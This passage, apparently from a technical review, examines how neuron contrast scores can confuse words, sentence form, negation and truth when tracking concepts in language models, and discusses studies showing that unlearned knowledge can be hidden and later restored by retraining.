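Errors in the data may explain part of the gap between the two comparisons. Suau and colleagues acknowledge inconsistencies in the sense labels. If a sentence about a musical note is labeled as a reminder, a unit that separates the senses correctly scores lower, while a unit that detects the word "note" keeps its score in the easier comparison because the word is still there. The researchers also suggest that separating senses may take a group of units instead of one.

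Other results from the same study are more favourable to the method. Suau and colleagues listed the top 1% of units for each concept and measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of units on both by the number on at least one. For "chair" meaning a seat, the overlap with "table" was 0.458. For "chair" meaning a professor's position, the closest concepts with other names were "fellow" (0.371) and "director" (0.297).

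The seat sense of "chair" was not among the five highest overlaps for the professor sense, so the overlap between the two senses must have been below 0.241, the fifth-highest value. At that level, their lists shared fewer than 39% of their units. The lists would have been nearly identical if both had consisted of detectors for the word "chair". The seat list shared about 63% of its units with the list for "table", a different word with a related meaning.

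This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the top units respond only to the word itself, but they could still be responding to other words in the sentence. Sentences about a professor's chair are likely to contain "university" or "department", and Suau and colleagues recorded each unit's highest output on any token. A unit that detected "university" could therefore separate the two senses without responding to "chair". Similarly, a unit that detected "phone" might separate Apple the company from the fruit.

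### Neurons that related words share

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested whether concepts that people consider similar share more neurons, using Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. If neurons followed only individual words, "cat" and "dog" would share few neurons.

1. Ask a language model to write sentences about each concept, half of them facts and half very short stories. Give it a dictionary definition so that it uses the intended sense.
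2. Use 400 of these sentences as positive examples and 1,000 sentences about other concepts as negative examples.
3. Find each concept's experts by Average Precision, trying thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9.
4. For each pair of concepts, divide the number of experts they share by the number of experts for either.
5. Compare the results with human ratings of similarity for 1,000 pairs of words.

The best threshold was a score of 0.5. With 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, a neuron that responded at random would score about 0.29, so the experts above this threshold do better than chance, but many are poor detectors. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.70 in the smallest model, 0.77 in the middle one and 0.79 in the largest, compared with an agreement of 0.84 between people.

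For comparison, the researchers took the final-layer vector for each word by itself. The similarity between these vectors correlated with the human ratings at no more than 0.25. This is a weak baseline, because the final layer of a Pythia model mainly serves to predict the next token, and a single word gives it no context. *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, reports that the researchers' method also outperforms sentence embeddings and sparse autoencoder features.

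Experts for broader categories are harder to explain as word detectors. In the largest model, Fedzechkina and colleagues found the neurons that were experts for all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", and 42% of these were also experts for "animal". The average across ten categories was 58%, compared with about 6% for random groupings. The instructions for writing the sentences ruled out naming specific types, so the sentences about animals shouldn't have mentioned dogs. A shared neuron that is also an expert for "animal" is therefore unlikely to be a detector for the word "dog". It could still be a detector for the word "animal", if enough of the sentences about dogs contained that word.

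The same instructions required the language model to refer to each concept only by its name. Nearly every positive sentence should therefore contain that name, so a neuron that detects only the word could easily score high. The sets of experts overlapped by about 0.8 when the researchers drew different sentences or used another model to write them. But the name was in the sentences each time, so this stability doesn't show whether the neurons responded to the name or the meaning.

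Raising the threshold also increased the share of MLP experts found in earlier layers. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that some experts may capture surface characteristics of a concept while others capture its meaning. If so, a researcher who keeps only the highest scores could end up with a larger share of neurons that respond to words rather than meaning.

The researchers also checked whether the neurons affect more than the words in the prompts. They activated the top 500 neurons for each concept in the middle-sized Pythia model, generated 5,000 texts, and counted words that GPT-4 had listed as related to the concept. These words became 3.32% more common. When the researchers excluded every word that appeared in the positive sentences, the increase was only 0.181%, though it was still positive for 58 of the 60 concepts tested.

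The small increase in unseen words is good evidence that the neurons affect related vocabulary. The drop from 3.32% to 0.181% is harder to interpret because, as Fedzechkina and colleagues point out, the words left after the exclusion tend to be rarer, so they had less room to increase. A comparison with words of similar frequency that did appear in the sentences would show how much of the drop comes from rarity.

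### Retraining data in the same form as the prompts

Prompts about different subjects can share a sentence pattern, which matters when the model sees the same pattern in retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* compared the effects of a shared subject and a shared form. The researchers took Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, after it had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it unlearn ten of the authors, then gave it details such as an author's place and date of birth and asked for the author's full name.

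They retrained the model on one of two sets of questions. One set covered the same authors but didn't ask for their names. For example, it asked where a named author was born. The other set asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. To measure how similar two texts were in form, the researchers used

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text),

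where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "A robin is a bird" becomes "A robin is not a bird" after four insertions, and the longer sentence has 21 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 4/21 = 0.81. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.4513 for the questions in the same form and 0.2349 for those about the same authors.

Retraining on the same form brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely. After 50 steps of it, retraining on other facts about the same authors brought back no names, but retraining on different authors brought names back after a few updates. An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name, so the model couldn't have worked it out from the other authors' names.

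The result is surprising because the questions about the same authors contained their names. This may be partly because those questions went from a name to a birthplace, while the test went from a birthplace to a name, and language models often learn a fact in only one direction. Questions about the same authors that also ended in a name, but were worded differently, would separate the effect of direction from the effect of wording.

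The researchers propose that unlearning suppressed the standard wording of the answers more than the names. They measured the model's average loss separately on stock phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", and on the names. Loss is high when the model assigns a token a low probability. The ratio of the stock-phrase loss to the name loss rose steadily during unlearning. Retraining on the same form made the stock phrases likely again, and the model also began producing the names again.

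The study also re-examines a benchmark called BLUR, which had suggested that retraining on a related topic brings back more forgotten material. BLUR's retraining sets differed in size, so the model received more updates from some than from others. When the number of updates was equal, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For trivia about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text brought back about as much as descriptions of the characters.

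The researchers attribute this to form as well, since the filler's similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.182, compared with 0.189 for the descriptions. This evidence is less convincing than the experiment with the invented authors. The similarity measure counts characters, and at such low values it may mostly reflect chance matches between letters. Filler text also doesn't have the form of a trivia question. The result fits equally well with the idea that almost any further training can partly undo weak unlearning.

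Sentence form could mislead a researcher who uses contrast scores to choose which neurons to prune. Suppose every affirmative prompt has the pattern "A robin is a bird", while the negative prompts are sentences like "The shop closes at six". Neurons that respond to the pattern "A … is a …" would score high for birds, so the researcher would prune them. The model might then fail a test written in that pattern, and retraining on "A trout is a fish" could restore both the neurons' scores and the correct answers. To the researcher, the bird concept would seem to have been removed and then to have returned, although the neurons responded to the sentence pattern and not to birds.

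Giving both sets the same pattern removes this error, because a neuron that responds only to the pattern will respond equally to both sets. But a neuron that does respond to birds may still depend on earlier layers that process the pattern. If removal damages those layers, the neuron's output on "A robin is a bird" falls, and so does the difference between that output and its output on "A hammer is a tool". Retraining on sentences about fish could repair those layers and raise the difference again without teaching the model anything about birds.

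In the study, the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors at the last token. After unlearning, the vectors for the forgotten questions were much closer to those for questions about different authors in the same form than to those for questions about the same authors in another form. These averages over whole vectors don't show what any single neuron does, but they suggest that form can matter more than subject at the last token, where researchers often score neurons.

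### Ways to keep words out of the score

Paraphrasing the prompts reduces the influence of sentence form on the score. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions to be forgotten in several ways before unlearning them. This lowered the questions' average similarity to the retraining questions of the same form from 0.4513 to 0.2241, and after 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining no longer brought the names back. A researcher scoring neurons could mix "A robin is a bird" with "Robins belong among the birds" and "One common bird is the robin". This would help exclude neurons that respond to a sentence pattern, but not those that respond to the word itself, because every version still contains "bird" or "birds". Negated queries need extra care because paraphrasing can change what the sentence denies.

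Replacing a word with a synonym helps test whether a neuron responds to the concept or only to the word. If a neuron has a contrast score of 3 with "Paris is a city" and 0 with "Paris is a metropolis", it probably responds to the word "city". It is better to report the two scores separately, because their average of 1.5 would suggest a moderate response to both. But exact synonyms are rare. "Metropolis" implies a large city, and "bird" has no everyday synonym. A neuron could also respond to both words because training linked it to each of them separately, so a high score with one synonym doesn't guarantee a high score with another.

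A description can avoid the concept's name, as in "It has feathers and sings from its nest at dawn". But a neuron that detects the word "feathers" or "nest" would still score high. Negative prompts can reuse some of those words, for example "The pillow has feathers and lies by an empty nest". The model also has to work out what the description is about. If a small model can't do this, a score near zero may mean that it didn't recognise the bird, even though it still has the concept. Asking the model to name the thing described would help to distinguish a failure to recognise the bird from a missing concept.

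A word with two senses can appear in both the affirmative and the negative prompts. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, so a researcher might compare "The crane laid an egg" with "The crane lifted a beam". As with "robin" earlier, though, a left-to-right model has identical activations on "crane" in both sentences. Putting the context first solves this, as in "Beside the nest stood the crane" and "Beside the scaffold stood the crane". The activations of a neuron that detects only the word "crane" then cancel out, but those of a neuron that carries information forward from "nest" do not. Varying the context reduces the influence of any single word, although sentences about birds will tend to share some vocabulary. This method also works for few concepts, and "crane" covers only one family of birds.

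Researchers can extend this control to concepts without a suitable double meaning by measuring the score at a token that both prompts share. If "Paris is a city" and "A hammer is a tool" both end in a full stop, they can compare activations there instead of on "city" and "tool". A neuron that responds only to the current token then scores close to zero. But attention can carry information about "city" to the full stop, so a high score there could still depend on the word rather than the concept. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may not carry information about the concept to the full stop.

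The researcher can control for retraining data by keeping some sentence patterns out of it and using them only for scoring, which should start before the removal. If the score falls in the pattern used to remove the concept but stays high in the held-out ones, the concept was probably never gone. If it falls in all of them but recovers only in the pattern used for retraining, the model may have relearned how to handle that pattern, or it may have learned about birds in a way that doesn't yet extend to other wordings. Keeping patterns separate is easy in a small experiment, but a pattern as common as "A … is a …" is almost impossible to exclude from ordinary training data, and character counts would miss many sentences that share its grammar but not its words.

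## How language models handle negation, and what that does to the score

Negated queries avoid most of these wording problems, but the comparison then depends on how the model handles "not", and language models have long handled it badly. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested two sizes of BERT, then a leading language model, on 72 simple sentences such as "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". For each sentence, she compared the probabilities of a true ending and a false one. "Bird" makes the first example true and the second false, and "tree" does the reverse. Both models gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones.

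The larger model's five likeliest endings for "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly". But when tested on a few extra sentences that someone might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", it preferred the true ending in every negated sentence. In negated sentences that people are less likely to say, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad", it again never preferred the true ending. Ettinger suspects that statements like the one about smokers were more common in the training text. If so, BERT may have learned which words tend to follow common phrases without learning what "not" does in general.

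### Newer models respond to "not" but often answer wrongly

Zhou and colleagues ran their 648 pairs of prompts on six newer open models. Each pair has two candidate answers, one right for the positive prompt and the other for the negated prompt. With "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", for example, the model should score "mammal" above "frog". They measured accuracy, the share of prompts for which the model scores the right answer above the wrong one. They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding the negation moves the scores towards the answer that is right for the negated prompt.

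A model can be sensitive to a negation and still get the answer wrong. Suppose it scores "frog" 6 points above "mammal" without the negation and only 2 points above with it. The negation shrinks the gap by 4 points, which is the right direction, so the pair counts as sensitive, but the model still scores "frog" higher.

| Model | Accuracy, positive prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Sensitivity |
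|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

Sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts any shift in the right direction, however small. But the shifts are far too consistent to be random, so the low accuracy doesn't mean these models ignore "not".

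Yoon and colleagues found similar failures on a larger and more varied set of questions, which they also gave to two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The figure was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

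The model repeated its original answer more often when its confidence in that answer had been higher. This complicates using negated queries to look for stored knowledge, because "not" may have the least effect on the answers the model has learned best.

### How models process "not"

Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could name an animal that is not an amphibian. In suppression, it raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. In construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that itself raises the scores of answers such as "mammal". They traced the process in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and found evidence of both.

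1. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the last token of the phrase that it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier reading that token can tell almost perfectly whether the phrase is negated.
2. In the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, attention carries a representation of the negated phrase to the last token of the prompt. For "not a gas" this output favours "solid", and for "not in Asia" it favours "America".
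3. MLPs in later layers raise the scores of answers that fit this representation.
4. Some attention heads in the later layers favour the answer that would be right without the negation, and they often override the rest.

To compare the two mechanisms, the researchers took the ten words that the attention output favoured most at each layer from 10 to 18. They used a language model to check whether any of these words related to the negated phrase as a whole, as "solid" does to "not a gas". The model found at least one in more than 80% of the examples. When they repeated the test with the ten words that the output suppressed most, the model found a word related to the concept itself in more than 30%. A single match is easy to find among up to ninety words per example, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. The gap suggests that construction is more common.

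The researchers tested the role of the late attention heads by allowing heads from a given layer onwards to attend only to the first token and the current one, so they could no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69% in all six models, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best layer for each model.

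Yoon and colleagues describe the mechanism in more detail, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. Some attention heads retrieve the original answer, "Madrid", by attending to "Spain", and they do this less when the question contains a negation. Other heads strengthen the general category, so the model still favours cities. A set of MLP neurons then favours particular replacements, such as "Paris". These neurons tend to favour similar replacements within a category, whatever the original answer. If the original answer is one they favour, the model is especially likely to repeat it.

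Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to the late heads that work against the negation, while Yoon and colleagues found that the correction was present in failed cases but weaker. In one head, attention to tokens like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded and from 38% to 17% when it failed. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes that negation causes in 256 selected neurons, the model repeated its original answer in 59% of the failed cases instead of all of them. Both explanations could be right, since the correction may be too weak because other heads oppose it.

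They also disagree about which mechanism matters more. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the neurons' changes in cases the model had got right, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the replacement fell by 1.06. The neurons therefore favoured the replacement mostly by lowering the original answer's probability more, which is closer to suppression than to construction. The disagreement may arise because Zhou and colleagues compared the mechanisms using the output of attention rather than single neurons.

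*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 pairs of sentences to look for the components that handle negation in the smallest GPT-2. It found the strongest effects in attention heads in layers 4 to 6. This is weak evidence for a localised mechanism, because switching off the chosen heads on a separate set of sentences changed the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755, in the opposite direction to the main result. The researchers also didn't fully trace the paths through the MLPs.

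Their measure is also hard to interpret. It is a word's log-probability after the affirmative text minus its log-probability after the negated text, and they count a positive result as a failure. But if the word is "France" and the affirmative text is "Paris is the capital of", a model that handles "not" correctly should produce a positive result.

### A shift that most negated prompts share

Yoon and colleagues measured how negation changes a model's internal state, which provides the most direct evidence about contrast scores. For each pair of prompts, they subtracted the vector at the last token of the original prompt from the vector at the last token of the negated one. They averaged these changes over many pairs and compared each change with the average. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the mean cosine similarity was 0.853, close to the maximum of 1. They call the shared direction the negation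 signal.

A cosine of 0.853 implies that, on average, at least 0.853² ≈ 73% of the squared length of a change lies along the shared direction, leaving at most 27% for anything specific to the prompt, such as whether it is about capitals or colours. This calculation isn't in the paper. If a neuron is one coordinate of the change vector, its contrast score at this token and layer will mostly reflect negation in general. The shared portion could be smaller for a typical neuron, because a few neurons with very large values can dominate a cosine.

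The researchers tested whether the signal affects the answer by subtracting it from the vector at the last token of the negated prompt and checking whether the model returned to its original answer. Gemma 3 12B did so in up to 48.6% of cases. The table gives the results for each model at one fixed layer. The first column isn't zero because some models occasionally repeated the original answer when the researchers reran the negated prompt.

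| Model | Layer | Original answer, signal left in | Original answer, signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% |

Removing the signal had no effect in Llama at this layer and only a small effect in Qwen. The choice of layer may be part of the reason, since removal had its largest effect in Llama at layer 13. The signal's position differs between models, so a layer chosen for Gemma may not suit Llama.

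In Gemma 3 12B, information about the negation reaches the last token indirectly. It first moves to the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", mainly in layers 8 to 11. It then moves from these and other words to the last token in layers 22 to 25. The direct path from "not" to the last token has almost no effect. A contrast score measured at the last token in layer 10 could therefore miss most of the effect of the negation, even though the model has already begun to process it.

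The results for single MLP neurons are more mixed. Yoon and colleagues scored 353,280 neurons by how much each one's change under negation contributed to the new answer. The top 1% accounted for 39.7% of the total positive score. If these were general negation neurons, the same ones should score highest whatever the question was about.

In an appendix to the paper, the researchers tested this by dividing the questions into 72 groups, each from one benchmark and about one relation, such as "capital of", and listing the top 256 neurons for each group. On average, these lists overlapped with the overall top 256 by 21.5%. If that figure is the share of each list, an average of about 55 neurons per list were also in the overall one, while two random lists would share fewer than one. So there is a common core of negation neurons, but most of the top neurons for a given relation are not part of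 it.

The real overlap may be higher, since some groups had as few as eight pairs of prompts and their lists would include some neurons by chance. The remaining neurons don't necessarily represent the relation, since some may promote a popular replacement, such as "Paris" for any question about a city.

### Three errors in an affirmed-minus-negated score

None of these studies used contrast scores to follow a removed concept, so the errors below are inferences from their results.

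As the city example showed, a neuron can represent a concept and still score close to zero with negated queries, and this is probably common. A model that answers "Madrid" to both versions of a question has evidently retrieved the fact both times, and the neurons involved may be almost equally active. A researcher who relies on the contrast score would miss these neurons when pruning the concept. After pruning and retraining, they could also conclude that the concept is absent while the same neurons still support it.

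Neurons that respond to negation itself can rank highly for every concept. This can happen when "not" lowers their activation, or when "not" raises it and the ranking ignores the sign of the score. Pruning these neurons would damage the model's handling of negation, so its answers to negated questions about birds could change even though its knowledge of birds had not. A simple check is to score neurons for several unrelated concepts and look for any that rank highly for all of them.

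Ranking neurons by absolute score can also put neurons for a replacement answer on the list. "An animal that is not a bird is a" may activate a neuron for mammals. If that neuron outputs 0.2 on the affirmative prompt and 1.9 on the negated one, its absolute score is 1.7, so it would look like a strong candidate for a bird neuron. This could be a serious problem in a retraining study. If the model's most likely replacement changed from "mammal" to "fish" during retraining, the mammal neuron would fall in the ranking and a fish neuron would rise, and the bird concept would seem to have moved from one neuron to the other.

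### Separating truth from negation

Adding "not" to a true sentence also makes it false, so a high contrast score may reflect a response to true statements in general. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) studied how a model's internal vectors vary with truth and with polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Their work offers a way to separate the two and explains why classifiers trained to tell true affirmative sentences from false ones failed on negated sentences.

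They found two directions in the vectors that relate to truth. Along the general truth direction, true sentences score higher than false ones whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, true sentences score higher than false ones when the sentences are affirmative and lower when they are negated. A classifier trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mixture of the two directions, because both separate true from false equally well on those sentences.

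The same idea applies to a single neuron, here one coordinate of a layer's output vector. Write its activation as

*a* = *m* + *n p* + *g t* + *q t p*,

where *p* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and *t* is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The neuron's average is *m*, and *n*, *g* and *q* measure its response to polarity, to truth in general and to polarity-sensitive truth. Bürger and colleagues have no separate term for *n*, because their formula gives affirmative and negated sentences separate averages.

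| Sentence | *p* | *t* | *t p* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | +1 | +1 | +1 | *m* + *n* + *g* + *q* |
| A robin is not a bird | −1 | −1 | +1 | *m* − *n* − *g* + *q* |
| A trout is a bird | +1 | −1 | −1 | *m* + *n* − *g* − *q* |
| A trout is not a bird | −1 | +1 | −1 | *m* − *n* + *g* − *q* |

The contrast score is 2*n* + 2*g* for the robin pair and 2*n* − 2*g* for the trout pair, so each score mixes polarity with truth. Averaging the two scores gives 2*n*, the response to polarity alone, and half their difference gives 2*g*, the response to truth. A researcher who uses only facts such as "A robin is a bird" can't separate *n* from *g*.

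The term *q* cancels out in both pairs. The product *t p* is +1 in both robin sentences and −1 in both trout sentences, so it depends on whether the animal is a bird and not on whether the sentence contains "not". A neuron with a large *q* therefore encodes what the researcher is looking for, but its contrast score is zero. To find it, the researcher has to subtract the average for the two trout sentences from the average for the two robin sentences, which gives 2*q*.

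Both kinds of truth response are strong in real models. In layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, the general direction separated true from false sentences with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The polarity-sensitive direction scored close to 1 on affirmative sentences and close to 0 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models.

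The balance between the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions changes with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured it at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more of it than the polarity-sensitive one. Classifiers trained on affirmative sentences at layers 4 to 10 labelled true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

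This pattern could distort a study of where a concept reappears. In the early layers, neurons may encode that a robin is a bird without being affected by "not", so their contrast scores would be low. In the middle layers, the model has combined the fact with the negation, and the general response to truth raises the scores. A researcher using negated queries might conclude that the concept is stored only in the middle layers when the early layers contain it too.

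*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a classifier generalizes from affirmative to negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the type of classifier. The paper tests Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues report that truth directions in that study generalized well to simple logical changes.

Training also affects how models handle negation. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The researchers trained a classifier on simple affirmative statements about cities and countries, then applied it to negated ones. They measured *d′*, the distance between the classifier's results for true and false statements in units of their spread. A negative value means the classifier has true and false reversed.

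| Model | *d′* before fine-tuning | *d′* after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −1.28 | +0.69 |
| Apertus | −1.43 | +3.05 |

Before fine-tuning, the classifier tracked whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the negation, just as *q* does. Both models also contained information about whether the negated statements were true, since other classifiers could extract it perfectly. Fine-tuning changed how the models combined "not" with facts they already contained.

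### Varying the concept and the negation separately

A two-by-two design can separate most of these responses. The researcher uses four sets of prompts, which affirm the concept, negate it, affirm an unrelated control concept and negate the control. For birds, with tools as the control, the sets could contain "A robin is a bird", "A robin is not a bird", "A hammer is a tool" and "A hammer is not a tool". Three quantities then describe each neuron:

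- Simple difference = concept affirmed − concept negated. This is the contrast score with negated queries.
- Concept effect = average of the two concept means − average of the two control means.
- Interaction = (concept affirmed − concept negated) − (control affirmed − control negated).

The concept effect measures how much more the neuron responds to birds than to tools, whether or not the prompt is negated. The interaction measures how much more "not" changes the response for birds than for tools. The activations below are invented.

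| Mean activation | Mention neuron | Assertion neuron | Negation neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept affirmed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Concept negated | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Control affirmed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Control negated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| **Simple difference** | 0.2 | 1.7 | −1.4 |
| **Concept effect** | 1.75 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **Interaction** | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0 |

The mention neuron responds whenever the prompt is about birds. Its simple difference is only 0.2, so an ordinary contrast score would miss it, but it has the largest concept effect of the three. The assertion neuron responds when a prompt states that something is a bird. Its interaction is as large as its simple difference because "not" doesn't change its response to the control prompts. The negation neuron responds to "not" in any sentence. It would rank second if the researcher used absolute differences, but its concept effect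 and interaction are both zero.

Comparing only the two affirmative sets would give a difference of 1.8 for both the mention neuron and the assertion neuron, so the researcher couldn't tell them apart. The concept effect also doesn't show whether a neuron responds to birds or only to the word "bird", so this design still needs the controls for wording described earlier.

Two more hypothetical neurons show how the design handles truth and replacement answers. The replacement neuron would require incomplete prompts, such as "An animal that is not a bird is a".

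| Mean activation | Truth neuron | Replacement neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Concept affirmed | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Concept negated | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Control affirmed | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Control negated | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Simple difference** | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| **Concept effect** | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Interaction** | 0 | −1.5 |

The truth neuron's effect cancels out in the interaction because negation makes the control sentences false too. The replacement neuron has a positive concept effect, and only its negative interaction shows that it responds to "not a bird" and hardly at all to "bird". The sign is therefore essential, and ranking by absolute value would bring back the error that the design was meant to remove.

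The four sets still can't distinguish a neuron that responds to statements that something is a bird from one that responds to true statements about birds. On the robin prompts, both could output 2.0 without "not" and 0.3 with it. Adding trout prompts distinguishes them, because "A trout is a bird" falsely states that something is a bird. The first neuron would output 2.0 for that prompt and the second 0.3. For "A trout is not a bird", the first would output 0.3 and the second 2.0.

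The interaction also needs more data than the other two quantities. If each set has *N* prompts and the activations vary independently with standard deviation *s*, the standard errors are

- *s*/√*N* for the concept effect,
- *s*√(2/*N*) for the simple difference,
- 2*s*/√*N* for the interaction.

With 50 prompts in each set and *s* = 1, these are 0.14, 0.20 and 0.28. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the concept effect would take four times as many prompts. Minimal pairs reduce the number needed, because the two prompts in a pair differ only in "not" and much of the variation between prompts cancels out.

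Even with enough data, retraining can change these quantities without changing the information about the concept stored in the model. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of questions to improve its handling of negation. On five other benchmarks, the share of originally correct answers that changed when the question was negated rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original questions hardly changed. Fine-tuning can also change how a model combines facts with "not", as it did in OLMo 2 and Apertus.

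Suppose the mention neuron's mean output on negated bird prompts falls from 1.8 to 0.4 after such training and its other three means stay the same. Its output on "A robin is a bird" is still 2.0, but its simple difference rises from 0.2 to 1.6 and its interaction from 0.1 to 1.5, so it can seem to have acquired the concept. As with the vehicle prompts earlier, reporting each mean separately would show which one changed. Testing the model on negated questions about unrelated facts at the same stages would help show whether the model has become better at handling "not" in general.

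## What the score can show when a concept is unlearned instead of pruned

Training a model to handle "not" better can change a neuron's score without changing what the model knows about birds. Unlearning is also further training, so it raises a similar problem. If a researcher prunes a concept and keeps the pruned neurons at zero, other neurons must be carrying the concept when it comes back. Unlearning leaves all the neurons in place, so the original neurons could carry the concept again.

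An unlearned model may stop giving the unwanted answers because it has lost the information, or because unlearning keeps it from using information it still has. In the second case, a concept that reappears after retraining never left the model, so there is no movement between neurons to find. Several recent studies suggest that common unlearning methods often hide knowledge without removing it, although some of their measurements have other explanations.

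### Neurons that suppress the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for hidden knowledge in two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They propose that unlearning often doesn't change the neurons that carry a fact, and instead trains other neurons, which they call "spurious unlearning neurons", to suppress the answer. If retraining disturbs these spurious neurons, the answer can return.

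To find them, a researcher has to know whether a neuron helps or hinders the answer, which a contrast score doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues use attribution instead:

attribution = activation × gradient of the answer's probability.

A neuron here is any single number that the attention or MLP parts of a layer compute. As in Yoon and colleagues' score, the gradient estimates the effect of a slightly higher activation. Attribution is the activation multiplied by the gradient, so a neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.02 has an attribution of 0.06 and supports the answer. If the gradient were −0.02, the attribution would be −0.06 and the neuron would work against the answer.

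1. Calculate each neuron's attribution on every token of every question in the forget set, which is the material the model should forget. Do this before and after unlearning.
2. For each question, take the neuron's highest and lowest attribution.
3. Average over the questions how far the highest value fell, which measures lost support for the answer, and how far the lowest value fell, which measures new suppression.
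4. Rank the neurons separately on the two measures and add up the largest values in each ranking.

On questions from FaithUn, a dataset about 200 celebrities, total new suppression was larger than total lost support for most unlearning methods. If unlearning had erased the facts, lost support should have been larger. The gradient difference method uses gradient ascent to make the forgotten answers less likely, and also trains the model on material it should keep. Under this method, support for the answers fell only in the last layers, and the suppression appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which tokens the model reads from.

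Part of this pattern may come from the measure itself, because the gradient of a probability depends on how high the probability already is. With two possible answers, the gradient is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.048 when *P* is 0.95 and 0.221 when *P* is 0.33. If unlearning lowered the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.33, a neuron's attribution would become more than four times as large even if its activation and its effect on the answer's score hadn't changed. Negative attributions would become more negative, which would count as new suppression. Positive attributions would become more positive, but this wouldn't affect the result because the measure sets any increase in support to zero.

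Yang and colleagues found that positive attributions also rose after gradient difference, which surprised them and which they interpreted as competition between neurons. Taking the gradient of the answer's raw score, before the model converts it into a probability, would help separate the two explanations.

They also tested for hidden knowledge without attributions, by converting the internal state at each layer directly into word predictions and checking whether the right answer scored above a randomly chosen wrong one. A model with no information about the answer should succeed half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, the success rate was only about 20% in layers 18 to 27. A model can't be wrong that consistently unless its internal state distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Some of this information may come from the unlearning itself, which trains the model to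 avoid particular answers, but the model contains it either way.

### What a contrast score would show

In a hypothetical model that has unlearned facts about birds, a knowledge neuron adds 2 points to the right answer's score for each unit of activation, and a suppressor neuron subtracts 2. The negative queries are not about birds.

| | Original | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neuron, affirmative mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
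| Knowledge neuron, negative mean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Knowledge neuron, contrast score** | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Suppressor, affirmative mean | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Suppressor, negative mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Suppressor, contrast score** | 0 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| **Right answer's score on affirmative queries** | 5.8 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

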